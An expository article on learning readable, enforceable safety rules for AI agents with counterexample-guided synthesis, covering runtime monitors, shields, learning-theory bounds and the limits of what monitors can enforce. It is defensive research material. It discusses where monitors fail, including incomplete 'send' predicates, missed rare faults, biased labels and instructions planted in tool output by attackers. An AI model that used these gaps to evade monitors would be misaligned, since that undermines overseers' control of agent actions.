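# Learning Readable Safety Rules for AI Agents from Counterexamples

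## How rules are learned from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method for constructing programs automatically by looping between a proposer and a checker. The proposer offers a candidate program, and the checker looks for a counterexample, which is a case on which the candidate gives the wrong answer. When the checker finds one, the proposer tries again with that case added to the ones it has to get right. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems meet their requirements, and its first users applied it to short, intricate pieces of code. Researchers have since tried using it to produce safety rules that people can read and machines can enforce, for AI systems that act in the world.

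### Agents, traces and rules

Some of these systems are controllers. A neural policy is a trained network that maps the state of an environment to an action. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of keeping a pendulum upright, where the state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the action is how hard to push. Others are language agents, language models that act through tools such as code, files, databases or a robot. The model reads the user's request and what has happened so far, picks a tool and its arguments, receives the result, and picks again. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that such agents now send email, move money, edit files and call outside services.

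A trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and results from a run of either kind of system. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on an event or state, such as "this command deletes files", and the vocabulary is the fixed set of predicates available for building rules. A rule is a symbolic condition on the agent's behavior that a program can evaluate and a person can read. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives an example, written in a few short lines of its notation, for an agent with access to a bank account: before any transfer, check whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, stop and ask the user to confirm.

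The main reason to use such a rule alongside a trained model is that training gives no guarantee. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training, or a second model that monitors the first, makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't rule it out. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20%. Newer models may well do better, but a company whose agent can issue refunds may want certain refunds to be impossible rather than just unlikely.

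A deterministic check before each action can provide this guarantee. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) implements such a check in the proof language Lean and tests it on τ²-bench with five compact language models. Without the check, the agents carried out at least 33 tool calls that the formal policy forbids; with it, they carried out none. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The equivalent for a neural policy is a shield, a program that runs alongside the policy and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe.

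A rule is also easier to inspect and repair than a network's weights. If a bank decides that payments to a customer's landlord need no confirmation, someone can add a predicate and edit a line. But somebody has to write the rules. Sankar and colleagues' policies for three customer-service domains contain 45 rules, which an automated tool drafted and people corrected by hand. Mondl and Maisel (2026) argue in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that hand-coded rules do not scale to the breadth of real policies. This is why a procedure that writes or repairs rules from cases is appealing.

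### The loop and its origin

CEGIS began as a way to finish partly written programs. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a sketch, a program template with blanks, which a synthesizer then filled in. The programmer also supplied a specification, a statement of required or forbidden behavior used to judge candidates. Here the specification was another program, typically slow and simple but correct. In the main demonstration, the synthesizer produced the most complex part of the AES cipher, a standard encryption algorithm, in about an hour.

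Write P(x) for the specification's output on input x, and S(x, c) for the sketch's output on x once the values c fill its blanks. The synthesizer has to establish that

∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

or in words, that some single filling is right on every input. The "every" is what makes the problem hard. CEGIS splits it into two easier searches, one for a filling that works on a few known inputs and one for an input that breaks a known filling:

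1. Start with a small set of cases, typically one random input.
2. The proposer looks for a candidate that gives the right answer on every case in the set. If no such candidate exists, the loop stops and reports failure.
3. The checker looks for any case at all on which that candidate gives the wrong answer. If it finds none, it accepts the candidate and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the counterexample joins the set, and the loop returns to step 2.

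A one-line sketch from Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, is enough to see this work. The sketch is t = x * ??, where ?? is the blank, and the requirement is that t equal x + x. Suppose the first random input is 0. Any number in the blank works for that input, so the proposer might return 7. The checker finds that x = 1 then gives 7 where it should give 2, and returns x = 1. Only 2 now fits both inputs, and 2 is right for all of them. The method depends on this happening often: a few well-chosen inputs pin down a program that is correct in general. (How many inputs the loop needs, and whether it ends at all, depends on the space of candidates.)

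The name came two years later, when Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík generalized the algorithm to multithreaded programs in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, then described the loop as a learner querying an oracle. The oracle is usually a solver, but under their definition it can also be a human user, and it need not be able to declare a candidate correct. This broader definition can cover learning safety rules, where the proposer may be a solver, a search procedure or a language model, and the checker may be much less certain than a proof tool.

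A technique with a similar name, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, uses counterexamples to refine a simplified model of an existing system, whereas CEGIS uses them to find a new program or rule.

### Two rounds on an email rule

Suppose a company runs a language agent that handles email, and its first safety rule is to block every email with an attachment. The vocabulary has three predicates: the email has an attachment, every recipient works at the company, and the text contains a password. A reviewer has labeled six traces, each a single email, as safe or unsafe. A false positive is a safe email that the rule blocks, and a false negative is an unsafe email that it allows.

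| Trace | Email | Attachment | All recipients internal | Password in text | Label | First rule | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer list to a private address | yes | no | no | unsafe | block | block | block |
| 2 | Slides to a colleague | yes | yes | no | safe | block (wrong) | allow | allow |
| 3 | Thank-you note to a customer | no | no | no | safe | allow | allow | allow |
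| 4 | Login details to a stranger | no | no | yes | unsafe | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | block |
| 5 | Lunch invitation to a colleague | no | yes | no | safe | allow | allow | allow |
| 6 | Payroll file and its password to an outside address | yes | no | yes | unsafe | block | block | block |

The set of cases starts with trace 1, which the first rule gets right. The checker runs the rule over the other traces and returns trace 2, a false positive. The rule is too broad, so the proposer adds an exception: block an email with an attachment unless every recipient works at the company. The proposer could instead have chosen "block all email to outsiders", which also fits traces 1 and 2, but the checker would then have returned trace 3.

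In the second round the checker returns trace 4, a false negative. This email has no attachment, so no exception to the existing condition can catch it, and the proposer adds a second branch:

`block if (has_attachment and not all_recipients_internal) or text_contains_password`

The new rule agrees with all six labels, and the checker accepts it. It is still short enough for a reader to understand and question. For instance, a reader might notice that it blocks sending a temporary password to a new colleague, a case that none of the six traces covers.

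### Four kinds of checker

How much an acceptance guarantees depends on the checker. The strongest checker is a proof tool. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the three inputs it needs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to verify. The tool reports whether the property holds, and typically gives a counterexample if it doesn't. A proof covers every case the models allow, including cases nobody has thought of. One way to prove that a system is safe is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no step leading out of it. The system starts inside this set and cannot leave it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

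However, the verdict applies only to the models. If the real pendulum is heavier than the modeled one, the proof does not cover it. Zhu and colleagues add that a proof about a simple program does not carry over to the network it imitates, so they run the program as a shield beside the network.

When proof isn't feasible, a simulator can replace the proof tool. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe methods that search for disturbances that make a system fail, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. A counterexample from a faithful simulator is as useful to the proposer as one from a proof tool. Acceptance is much weaker evidence, because it means only that the search found no counterexample. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*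 (2026) states that such a search gives no formal proof of correctness.

When cases are labeled, as in the email example, a rule set is accepted if it agrees with the labels. Sometimes partial agreement is enough, as in *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which stops once a rule set's score on labeled traces reaches a target. Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on that remark, notes that Dijkstra allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, which can be proved correct by testing every input.

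The email rule looks like such a case. Three yes-or-no predicates allow eight combinations, and the table covers six. The two missing ones are passwords sent to colleagues, with and without an attachment. Labeling those two would still not prove the rule right, because the real inputs are emails, not table rows. A signed contract on its way to the company's outside lawyers falls in the same row as the customer list in trace 1, so no rule built from these predicates can allow one and block the other.

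A person who reads the rule might catch that, since they can think of cases outside the traces and the vocabulary. Their acceptance means only that they found no objection in the time they had. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they checked carefully and understood the rule, and neither is safe to assume.

### Where the judgment comes from

The programmer of 2006 already had a correct program, which served as the specification, and the loop found faster code that matched it. With safety rules, people are often still looking for the specification. Nobody has a slow but correct program that sorts safe emails from unsafe ones, and if they did, they could use it as the rule. The central difficulty in applying CEGIS to AI agents is that step 3 of the loop still needs a judgment of right and wrong, which has to come from something other than a finished specification.

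For physical systems, a requirement on the whole system can supply part of the specification. Seshia and colleagues question how to specify the module in a car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and suggest instead requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for designing and analyzing AI-based systems, likewise tests perception components as part of the complete system. When the aim is to extract a readable program from a trained network, the network's outputs can serve as the reference answers. Success is then measured by fidelity, which is how often the program agrees with the network, so a program with perfect fidelity to an unsafe network is also unsafe.

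For language agents, the judgment mostly comes from people, through labels or written policies. Jha and Seshia observe that formal synthesis typically assumes the labels are correct, which is a large assumption for safety labels. If a reviewer mistakenly marks trace 4 as safe, the checker accepts the rule after round 1 and the passwords leak. Enforcing the rule strictly does not prevent this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the runtime guarantees of recent systems as conditional on the supplied policy being correct, and Sankar and colleagues attach the same condition to their theorem.

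Applying a rule's vocabulary also takes judgment. Even for a seemingly factual predicate like "the text contains a password", some program or model has to decide whether it holds for each email. *What Can Be Enforced?* lists fallible predicates among the ways language agents strain the classical theory of enforcement.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the loop can produce good rules under these conditions. Theorems cover when the loop ends and what its rules can express. Some experiments on neural controllers back their results with proofs, while others extract readable programs from trained systems or test learned rules on language-agent benchmarks. Reviews of real requirements count how many could become symbolic rules, and a smaller body of work studies whether people can read and correct the rules.

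## When the loop ends and how many counterexamples it needs

Whether the loop stops, and after how many rounds, depends on which rules the proposer can choose from and which cases the checker returns. Learning theorists had studied both questions for decades before CEGIS existed. Many of their theorems apply to safety rules because a rule sorts cases into two groups. Jha and Seshia connected that work to CEGIS and added new theorems.

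### Questions to an oracle

In their model, the proposer can learn about the specification only by querying an oracle, a generalized checker. What it can learn depends on the kinds of query the oracle accepts. In a membership query, the proposer picks one case and gets its label. In a counterexample query, it submits a whole candidate and gets back a case that the candidate gets wrong, or nothing if the oracle fails to find one. A correctness query is harder to answer because the oracle must either confirm the candidate or refute it. A proof tool can often do this, while a simulator can answer only counterexample queries. When exactly one rule is right, learning theorists call a correctness query an equivalence query.

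The loop must end if the number of candidates is finite. Each new candidate has to fit every case collected so far, so a refuted candidate never comes back, and N candidates allow at most N − 1 counterexamples. A solver automatically returns only candidates that fit the earlier cases, but a language model may not. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* that models asked for text-matching patterns sometimes returned ones that contradicted the examples in the prompt, so the researchers added an inner loop that sends such patterns back for repair.

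There is no such guarantee with infinitely many candidates. Suppose every rule either allows at most k refunds in a session or sets no limit, and the right rule sets no limit. A proposer that tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will never finish, because each proposal is answered with a safe session that has one more refund. A proposer that starts with "no limit" finishes at once. If the right rule did set a limit, this proposer would still finish, because an unsafe session with, for example, nine refunds would leave only the limits from zero to eight. So the loop can still end with infinitely many candidates, but whether it does depends on the order of the proposals.

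For infinite sets of rules, Jha and Seshia therefore use a weaker standard of success. The proposer must settle on the right rule after finitely many cases, but it need not be able to detect that it has. This standard is of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. Fixing the vocabulary and limiting the length of rules avoids the problem by making the set finite, but may exclude the right rule.

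### Does the choice of counterexample matter?

A checker may return any counterexample it finds, or it may look for the smallest one, such as the shortest trace. Jha and Seshia prove that returning the smallest one does not enlarge the set of rules the loop can learn, because the proposer can find it from any counterexample. The proposer submits new candidates that each permit a single case the original candidate permitted, starting with the smallest case. When the checker first refutes one of these candidates, the case it permits is the smallest counterexample. This search may take many extra queries, and the theorem does not address speed.

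Limiting the size of the cases a checker examines can keep the loop from learning the right rule. Testers often run a simulation only about as long as the longest run known to be good, assuming that faults will show up by then. Suppose the right rule allows at most five refunds in a session. Every safe session then has five or fewer, and every session that could expose an overly generous rule has six or more. A checker that looks only at sessions smaller than the largest safe one seen so far will never find a counterexample, so it will accept a limit of fifty refunds. Jha and Seshia prove that, when the proposer can store every case, the loop can learn strictly less with this kind of checker than with an unrestricted one. The same is true of a checker with a fixed cap on the size of its counterexamples.

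If the proposer can store only its current candidate and a fixed amount of other data, some families of rules become learnable only with an unrestricted checker, and others only with a checker whose counterexamples stay below the largest positive example seen so far. The restricted checker's replies depend on earlier examples, so the proposer can submit probes to recover examples it no longer stores. Jha and Seshia built an artificial family of number sets to prove this, and the result probably matters little for agents, whose traces take little space to store.

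### The fewest cases that could be enough

For a finite set of candidates, Jha and Seshia show that learning with the fewest possible counterexamples is NP-hard for any method whose oracle answers correctness queries. Each counterexample refutes some of the wrong candidates, so finding the fewest that refute all of them amounts to covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, a standard problem with no known algorithm that is fast on every instance. The theorem applies only to the shortest possible run, so a loop that uses more counterexamples than it needs can still be fast.

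A related measure is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced. They imagine a helpful teacher who picks labeled cases until only one rule in the class C fits them. Each rule c has a shortest such sequence, and the teaching dimension is the length of that sequence for the rule that is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (the fewest labeled cases that single out c)

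The teaching dimension can be very large even for simple rules. For example, an agent might be able to run 1,000 commands, with a class of 1,001 rules: "allow everything", and for each command a rule that forbids only that one. To teach "allow everything", the teacher has to show that all 1,000 commands are safe, since any command left out might be the forbidden one. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can reach |C| − 1, the highest possible value. Removing "allow everything" from the class reduces the teaching dimension to one.

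Jha and Seshia present the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of counterexamples that CEGIS needs in the worst case. This is correct if the cases alone must identify the rule, but a checker that can confirm a candidate provides extra information. In the example, the proposer can submit "allow everything" first. A proof tool will either accept it or return the one forbidden command, so the loop needs at most one counterexample where a teacher needs 1,000. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) describes the same shortcut for a similar class. The shortcut doesn't work with a simulator, which cannot confirm a candidate.

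### Twenty predicates and 21 counterexamples

A conjunction is a list of conditions that must all hold. With 20 predicates, each of which a rule can require, negate or leave out, there are 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The general limit of N − 1 counterexamples is therefore too high to be useful, but a simple proposer needs at most 21. Its method is a special case of an algorithm in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which adapts earlier work by Leslie Valiant.

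The proposer starts from the most specific rule possible, which requires every predicate and also its negation. Nothing can satisfy that rule. Whenever the checker returns a case that the rule should have matched, the proposer deletes the conditions that the case fails. Here is a run with four predicates, for an agent that may delete a file only if the file is in a temporary folder and is not open in another program:

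| Safe deletion that the checker returns | Conditions left in the rule |
|---|---|
| (start) | temporary, not temporary, backed up, not backed up, open, not open, requested, not requested |
| Temporary, backed up, not open, requested | temporary, backed up, not open, requested |
| Temporary, not backed up, not open, requested | temporary, not open, requested |
| Temporary, backed up, not open, not requested | temporary, not open |

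The proposer never removes a condition that belongs in the right rule, because every safe deletion satisfies all the conditions in that rule. Its candidate is therefore always too strict or exactly right, and every counterexample is a safe deletion that the candidate blocks. With 20 predicates, the first counterexample removes 20 of the 40 starting conditions, one from each pair. Each later counterexample removes at least one of the remaining 20, so the loop needs at most 1 + 20 = 21 counterexamples. If the right rule has three conditions, it needs at most 18, because those three are never removed.

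So few counterexamples are enough because they eliminate candidate rules quickly. The first reduces the 3.5 billion possible conjunctions to 2^20, about a million, and each condition deleted after that halves the number remaining.

Better counterexamples would speed this up further. According to *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*, a teacher can single out a conjunction of r conditions among n predicates with min(r + 2, n + 1) cases, so five cases are enough for a rule with three conditions among 20 predicates. Two of the five are safe cases that differ in every irrelevant predicate, and the other three each break one real condition. Angluin shows that if the checker reports only "right" or "wrong", with no counterexample, the worst case for 20 predicates is at least 2^20 − 1 queries, or 1,048,575.

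All the mistakes during learning are false positives, because the conjunction describes what the agent may do. If it described what to block, the first candidate would block nothing, and every counterexample would be an unsafe action that the rule let through, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a live system.

### Rules with several branches

Real policies usually have exceptions and alternatives. For example, a policy might let the agent delete a file if it is temporary and not open, or if the user requested the deletion and the file is backed up. One safe deletion might involve a temporary file that is not open or backed up, and whose deletion the user did not request. Another might involve a permanent file that is open and backed up, and whose deletion the user did request. These cases have no conditions in common, so the proposer above would drop every condition and allow all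 deletions. To avoid this, it has to work out which alternative each safe case satisfies, which the counterexamples do not specify.

Angluin proved in 1990 that no proposer can learn every rule of this form in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone. The proof describes a checker that answers truthfully but always picks a counterexample that rules out only a tiny fraction of the remaining possibilities. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) later showed that roughly 2^√n queries are necessary and sufficient for n predicates, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Both results require the proposer to submit candidates in the same several-branch form as the rule being learned.

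Dropping that requirement helps, but the result is harder to read. A two-branch rule is equivalent to a list of either-or conditions. For the deletion rule, these are "temporary or requested", "temporary or backed up", "not open or requested" and "not open or backed up". Angluin's elimination method can learn such lists from at most (2n + 1)^k counterexamples, where n is the number of predicates and k the number of branches. With 20 predicates, that is 1,681 for two branches and about 2.8 million for four. Angluin also describes a strategy that needs only about log₂ N counterexamples for any finite class of N rules. At each step the proposer submits the majority verdict of all the remaining rules, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. The majority verdict of a class of conjunctions is itself a conjunction, but in general it may not correspond to any rule that a person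 could read.

The proposer can also keep the readable form and ask membership queries, which are questions about the label of a single case. If no branch contains a negated predicate, Angluin's algorithm learns a rule with m branches over n predicates from at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. For five branches and 20 predicates, the limits are six candidate rules and 100 single-case questions. When the checker returns a case that the rule misses, the proposer switches off the case's predicates one at a time and asks whether the label stays the same. The predicates that it can't switch off without changing the label form a new branch. A person could answer these questions, but Angluin warns that the cases may be hard to construct, giving the example of simulated X-rays with exactly the features to be tested. An email that differs from a real one in a single predicate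 might be just as hard to produce.

Lee, Servedio and Wan show in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* that even rules with at most two branches have a worst-case teaching dimension exponential in n, the number of predicates. For example, to single out "Block if the text contains a password" when there are 20 predicates, a teacher has to exclude every rule that also blocks one exact combination of the other 19, which takes 2^19 cases, or 524,288. The average for rules with at most s branches is far lower. It grows only in proportion to n times s, because most of these rules use all s branches and are easy to teach. But this average weights all rules equally, and people who write policies favor short ones. A short rule that may have a rare exception is hard to confirm from cases alone.

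### Rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "after reading a secret file, send nothing outside the company until someone approves it". A finite automaton can express this. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as events occur, and treats each state as allowed or forbidden. Angluin's 1990 result also rules out learning automata efficiently from equivalence queries alone, but Angluin's earlier L* algorithm does it by adding membership queries. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, gives a version that works as follows:

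1. Keep a list of event sequences, one for each state found so far, and a list of test continuations. Both start with only the empty sequence.
2. Extend each listed sequence by each possible event, and ask whether the result is allowed when followed by each test continuation. If the answers match those of no listed sequence, add the extended sequence as a new state. Repeat until nothing new appears.
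3. Build the automaton and submit it to the checker.
4. If a counterexample comes back, use membership queries to locate a point where the automaton goes wrong. This yields a new state and a new test continuation. Return to step 2.

For the secret-file rule, the events are "read", "approve" and "send". Each is allowed on its own, so the first automaton has one state and permits everything. The checker returns the counterexample "read, send". Membership queries then show that "send" is allowed at the start but not after "read", which gives a second state. Step 2 finds a third, for traces that have already broken the rule. The automaton is now correct after one counterexample.

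Learning an automaton with m states takes at most m equivalence queries and m²(1 + e) + m log₂ n membership queries, where e is the number of event types and n is the length of the longest counterexample. For five states, ten event types and counterexamples of up to 100 events, that limit on membership queries is about 310. A program can easily answer that many, and researchers have extracted automata from trained networks by using the networks to answer the queries. A person would have to judge about 310 event sequences, some quite artificial.

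### What sampling gives up

So far the checker has found a counterexample whenever one existed. Angluin thought this too much to expect from a human expert, and suggested testing the candidate on randomly drawn labeled cases instead. If a candidate is wrong on a fraction p of cases, a single random case misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all miss it with probability

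(1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one case in a thousand, 1,000 samples have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it, and 3,000 samples have about a 5% chance. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would meet the fault about ten times a day. If a fault affects one case in a million, reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about three million samples.

A loop tests many candidates, and each test could accept a faulty one. Angluin therefore varies the number of samples by round to keep the total risk below a chosen limit. The conjunction learner submits at most 22 candidates, and testing each on about 6,100 samples would keep the overall chance of accepting a rule that is wrong in one case in a thousand below 5%.

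The formula also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same mix of cases the agent will face in use. An attacker breaks that assumption, because a fault that affects one ordinary email in a million could affect every email from someone who has discovered it.

### What mislabeled cases do

All of these results depend on correct labels. Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly and never presents the same case as both a positive and a negative example. In the deletion example, suppose a reviewer marks the deletion of an open file as safe. The proposer then drops the condition "not open" and cannot restore it, because it only ever drops conditions. If the checker later returns an unsafe deletion that the weakened rule allows, no conjunction fits all the labels and the loop reports failure. If the checker returns no such case, the loop accepts the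 faulty rule without warning.

The proposer can tolerate random labeling mistakes if it looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels instead of requiring a perfect fit. *Learning from Noisy Examples*, a 1988 paper by Angluin and Philip Laird, covers the case where each label is wrong independently with probability η. According to the summary in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, an approximately correct rule is still learnable for any η below one half, from a number of examples polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η) and the desired accuracy and confidence. The value of 1/(1 − 2η) rises from 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong to 50 when 49% are.

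Angluin and colleagues show that automata and some other classes can still be learned in polynomial time when an adversary corrupts some of the answers to membership queries, as long as the checker answers the equivalence queries correctly.

None of this helps with errors that follow a pattern. Angluin noted in 1988 that wrong answers may reflect "some consistent ignorance or bias of the informant". If reviewers always mark deletions of open files as safe, their labels describe a rule that permits such deletions. More samples make the loop more likely to find that rule, and an exact checker using the same labels would confirm it.

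## What a rule over recorded behavior can and cannot express

Even with correct labels and unlimited search time, the loop may have no good rule to find. The vocabulary may lack the fact that separates safe traces from unsafe ones, or the requirement may concern something no single trace can show.

### The vocabulary ceiling

In the email example, no rule could distinguish the signed contract from the customer list, because every predicate had the same value for both. If two traces match on every predicate but only one is safe, every rule misclassifies one of them.

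This gives a simple way to calculate the fewest errors any rule can make. Group the traces by their pattern of predicate values, and let u be the number of unsafe traces and s the number of safe traces in a group. A rule has to block the whole group, which makes s errors, or allow the whole group, which makes u errors. The choice for one group doesn't restrict the choice for another, so

fewest possible errors = sum over all patterns of min(u, s)

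Suppose a reviewer has labeled 100 sessions of a coding agent, and the vocabulary has three predicates: the session deletes system files, reads a credential (such as a password or access key), or contacts an outside host. Only four of the eight possible patterns occur:

| Pattern | Unsafe | Safe | Better verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes system files only | 30 | 0 | block | 0 |
| None of the three | 0 | 50 | allow | 0 |
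| Reads a credential and contacts an outside host | 8 | 4 | block | 4 false positives |
| Contacts an outside host only | 2 | 6 | allow | 2 false negatives |

Any rule over these predicates makes at least 0 + 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 errors on these traces, so none can exceed 94% accuracy. A loop that requires a perfect fit will report failure, and labeling more sessions won't help.

Someone who cares more about missed attacks than about interruptions might prefer to block the last group as well. That removes both false negatives but adds six false positives, raising the total from six errors to ten. *What Can Be Enforced?* generalizes this trade-off. For any fixed information available before an action, each tolerated rate of misses has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. No combination of rules or classifiers using the same information can do better, and neither could a neural network that received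 only the three predicates.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much one missing fact can matter. It uses 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and instructions, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from the output of a tool, where an attacker could have planted it. Any check that looks only at the action must score 50%, the same as guessing. When the source was visible, a judge model with seven billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 97% of pairs, compared with 56% for a three-billion-parameter judge and 50% for a half-billion-parameter one. So the vocabulary has to include the instruction's source, and whatever evaluates the predicate has to be good enough to use it.

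### What a new predicate costs

The usual response to the ceiling is to add a predicate. This can never raise the floor, because splitting a group lets the rule treat its parts differently. But even irrelevant predicates, such as ones that record the time of day, can lower the floor. Seven predicates allow 128 patterns, and if each of the 100 sessions has its own pattern, the floor is zero whatever the predicates record. A low floor on recorded traces is therefore weak evidence that the vocabulary will work on new ones.

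A new predicate also enlarges the search. With n predicates there are 2^n patterns, and a rule can block or allow each one, which makes 2^(2^n) possible rules. Each added predicate squares the number of rules, from 256 with three predicates to 65,536 with four and about 4.3 billion with five. Restricting the form of the rule makes this growth much slower. If rules must be conjunctions, for example, each new predicate only triples their number, and the elimination method needs at most one more counterexample.

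In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied this drawback in CEGIS itself. They proved that if the candidates include every possible function on a finite set of inputs, then for every proposer there is a problem it can solve only after seeing every input, even when the checker picks the most helpful counterexamples. For unrestricted rules over 20 predicates, that would mean about a million cases.

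They also ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems that each required finding an invariant of a short program, using six increasingly expressive languages. On one problem, the tool LoopInvGen failed with the least expressive language, which could test only whether numbers were equal. It succeeded in 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds when comparisons such as "less than" were added, but needed 88 rounds and 68 seconds with full integer arithmetic.

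Such a slowdown could occur because the tool has more candidates to search in each round, or because it finds more wrong candidates that happen to fit the cases so far. Among the runs where a richer language made LoopInvGen slower, Padhi and colleagues found that the number of rounds stayed the same in 67%, which points to the larger search, and rose in 27%, which points to accidental fits. They propose running the search in several languages at once, from poor to rich, and taking the first answer. This reduced failures for all five tools but required more computing. For safety rules, these results suggest starting with a small vocabulary and adding a predicate only when the existing ones cannot separate the cases.

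### Order and memory

Suppose the eight unsafe sessions in the table's third group read a credential and then contacted an outside host, while the four safe ones contacted the host first. The three predicates record what happened in a session but not in what order, so their values are the same for both the safe and unsafe sessions.

Rules that test one event at a time, like those of Ma and colleagues, also cannot distinguish a credential read followed by an outside contact from the same two events in reverse order. They can only block credential reads, outside contacts, both or neither, whatever the order. Blocking either kind of event altogether would stop a lot of ordinary work.

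Linear temporal logic can state the difference. It adds operators for time to ordinary yes-or-no conditions. One of these, written □, means "now and at every later step". The rule becomes

□(reads_credential → □ ¬contacts_outside)

or in words, at every step, if the agent reads a credential, then from that step on it does not contact an outside host. An unsafe session breaks the rule when the contact follows the read. A safe session satisfies it, because no contact comes after the read. The rule also catches a single command that reads a key and uploads it. With this distinction available, the third group splits into eight unsafe and four safe sessions, and the floor falls from six errors to two.

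Checking such a formula on a recorded trace is easy. A temporal safety rule on a finite trace unfolds into a plain logical formula that a solver can decide, and *VIGIL* (2026), a runtime monitor for agents, uses this property. For a trace of three events, the credential rule unfolds into six checks, one for each pair of a read position and a contact position at or after it.

A monitor doesn't need the whole trace, because an automaton like the one for the secret-file rule can follow the run as it happens. In Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the automaton for "no sending after reading a file" has only two states, so the monitor needs just one bit of memory. Adding a predicate such as "the agent has already read a credential" to the vocabulary has the same effect, since a rule about single events is then enough. But someone has to think of that predicate, whereas a temporal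 language lets the proposer build it.

Either version depends on the predicates being complete. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the "send" predicate has to cover them all. For a coding agent, these might include a web request, a push to a code repository, or a lookup of an internet address with the secret embedded in it.

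Richer languages are also harder to analyze. Someone maintaining a rule set might want to know whether a rule can ever fire, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no program can answer this for every rule if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. A program can answer it for every rule in a restricted language where counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. That language can still express daily spending caps for each recipient and "send nothing after the user revokes access". The program's memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the rule, but it may take a long time to run.

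People also make mistakes with temporal formulas. Moving one bracket in the credential rule gives (□ reads_credential) → (□ ¬contacts_outside), which forbids outside contact only in sessions where every step reads a credential.

### What a monitor can enforce

A rule that correctly classifies finished traces may be impossible to enforce while the agent is running. For example, a rule might require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Anyone can check this in the record of a completed session, but when the agent is about to pay, a monitor has no way to determine whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a session that would have followed the rule.

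Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the distinction that explains this. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. Whenever a run violates it, there is a point by which the violation has occurred and after which nothing can repair it. A liveness property says that some good thing eventually happens. However a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. In symbols, for a property P, finite runs α and continuations β:

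- Safety: every infinite run outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- Liveness: every finite run α has some β such that αβ is in P.

The credential rule is a safety property, and "every support request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent only asks questions until the user consents" combines the safety property "the agent does nothing else before consent" with the liveness property "the user eventually consents", and a monitor can enforce only the safety property.

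Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. For example, "no user waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is 60 execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it because halting the program also stops the step count, although the user still doesn't get served.

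That last case shows a more general weakness of safety rules. An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety rule that can be satisfied. If a medical assistant causes harm by failing to pass on an alarming test result, a reviewer can label the trace unsafe, but the trace contains no action to block.

A monitor that can change what the agent does can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor can hold back a payment while the program continues as if it had gone through, then release it once the confirmation arrives. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged. Under both conditions, these monitors can enforce essentially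 every safety property and some non-safety properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

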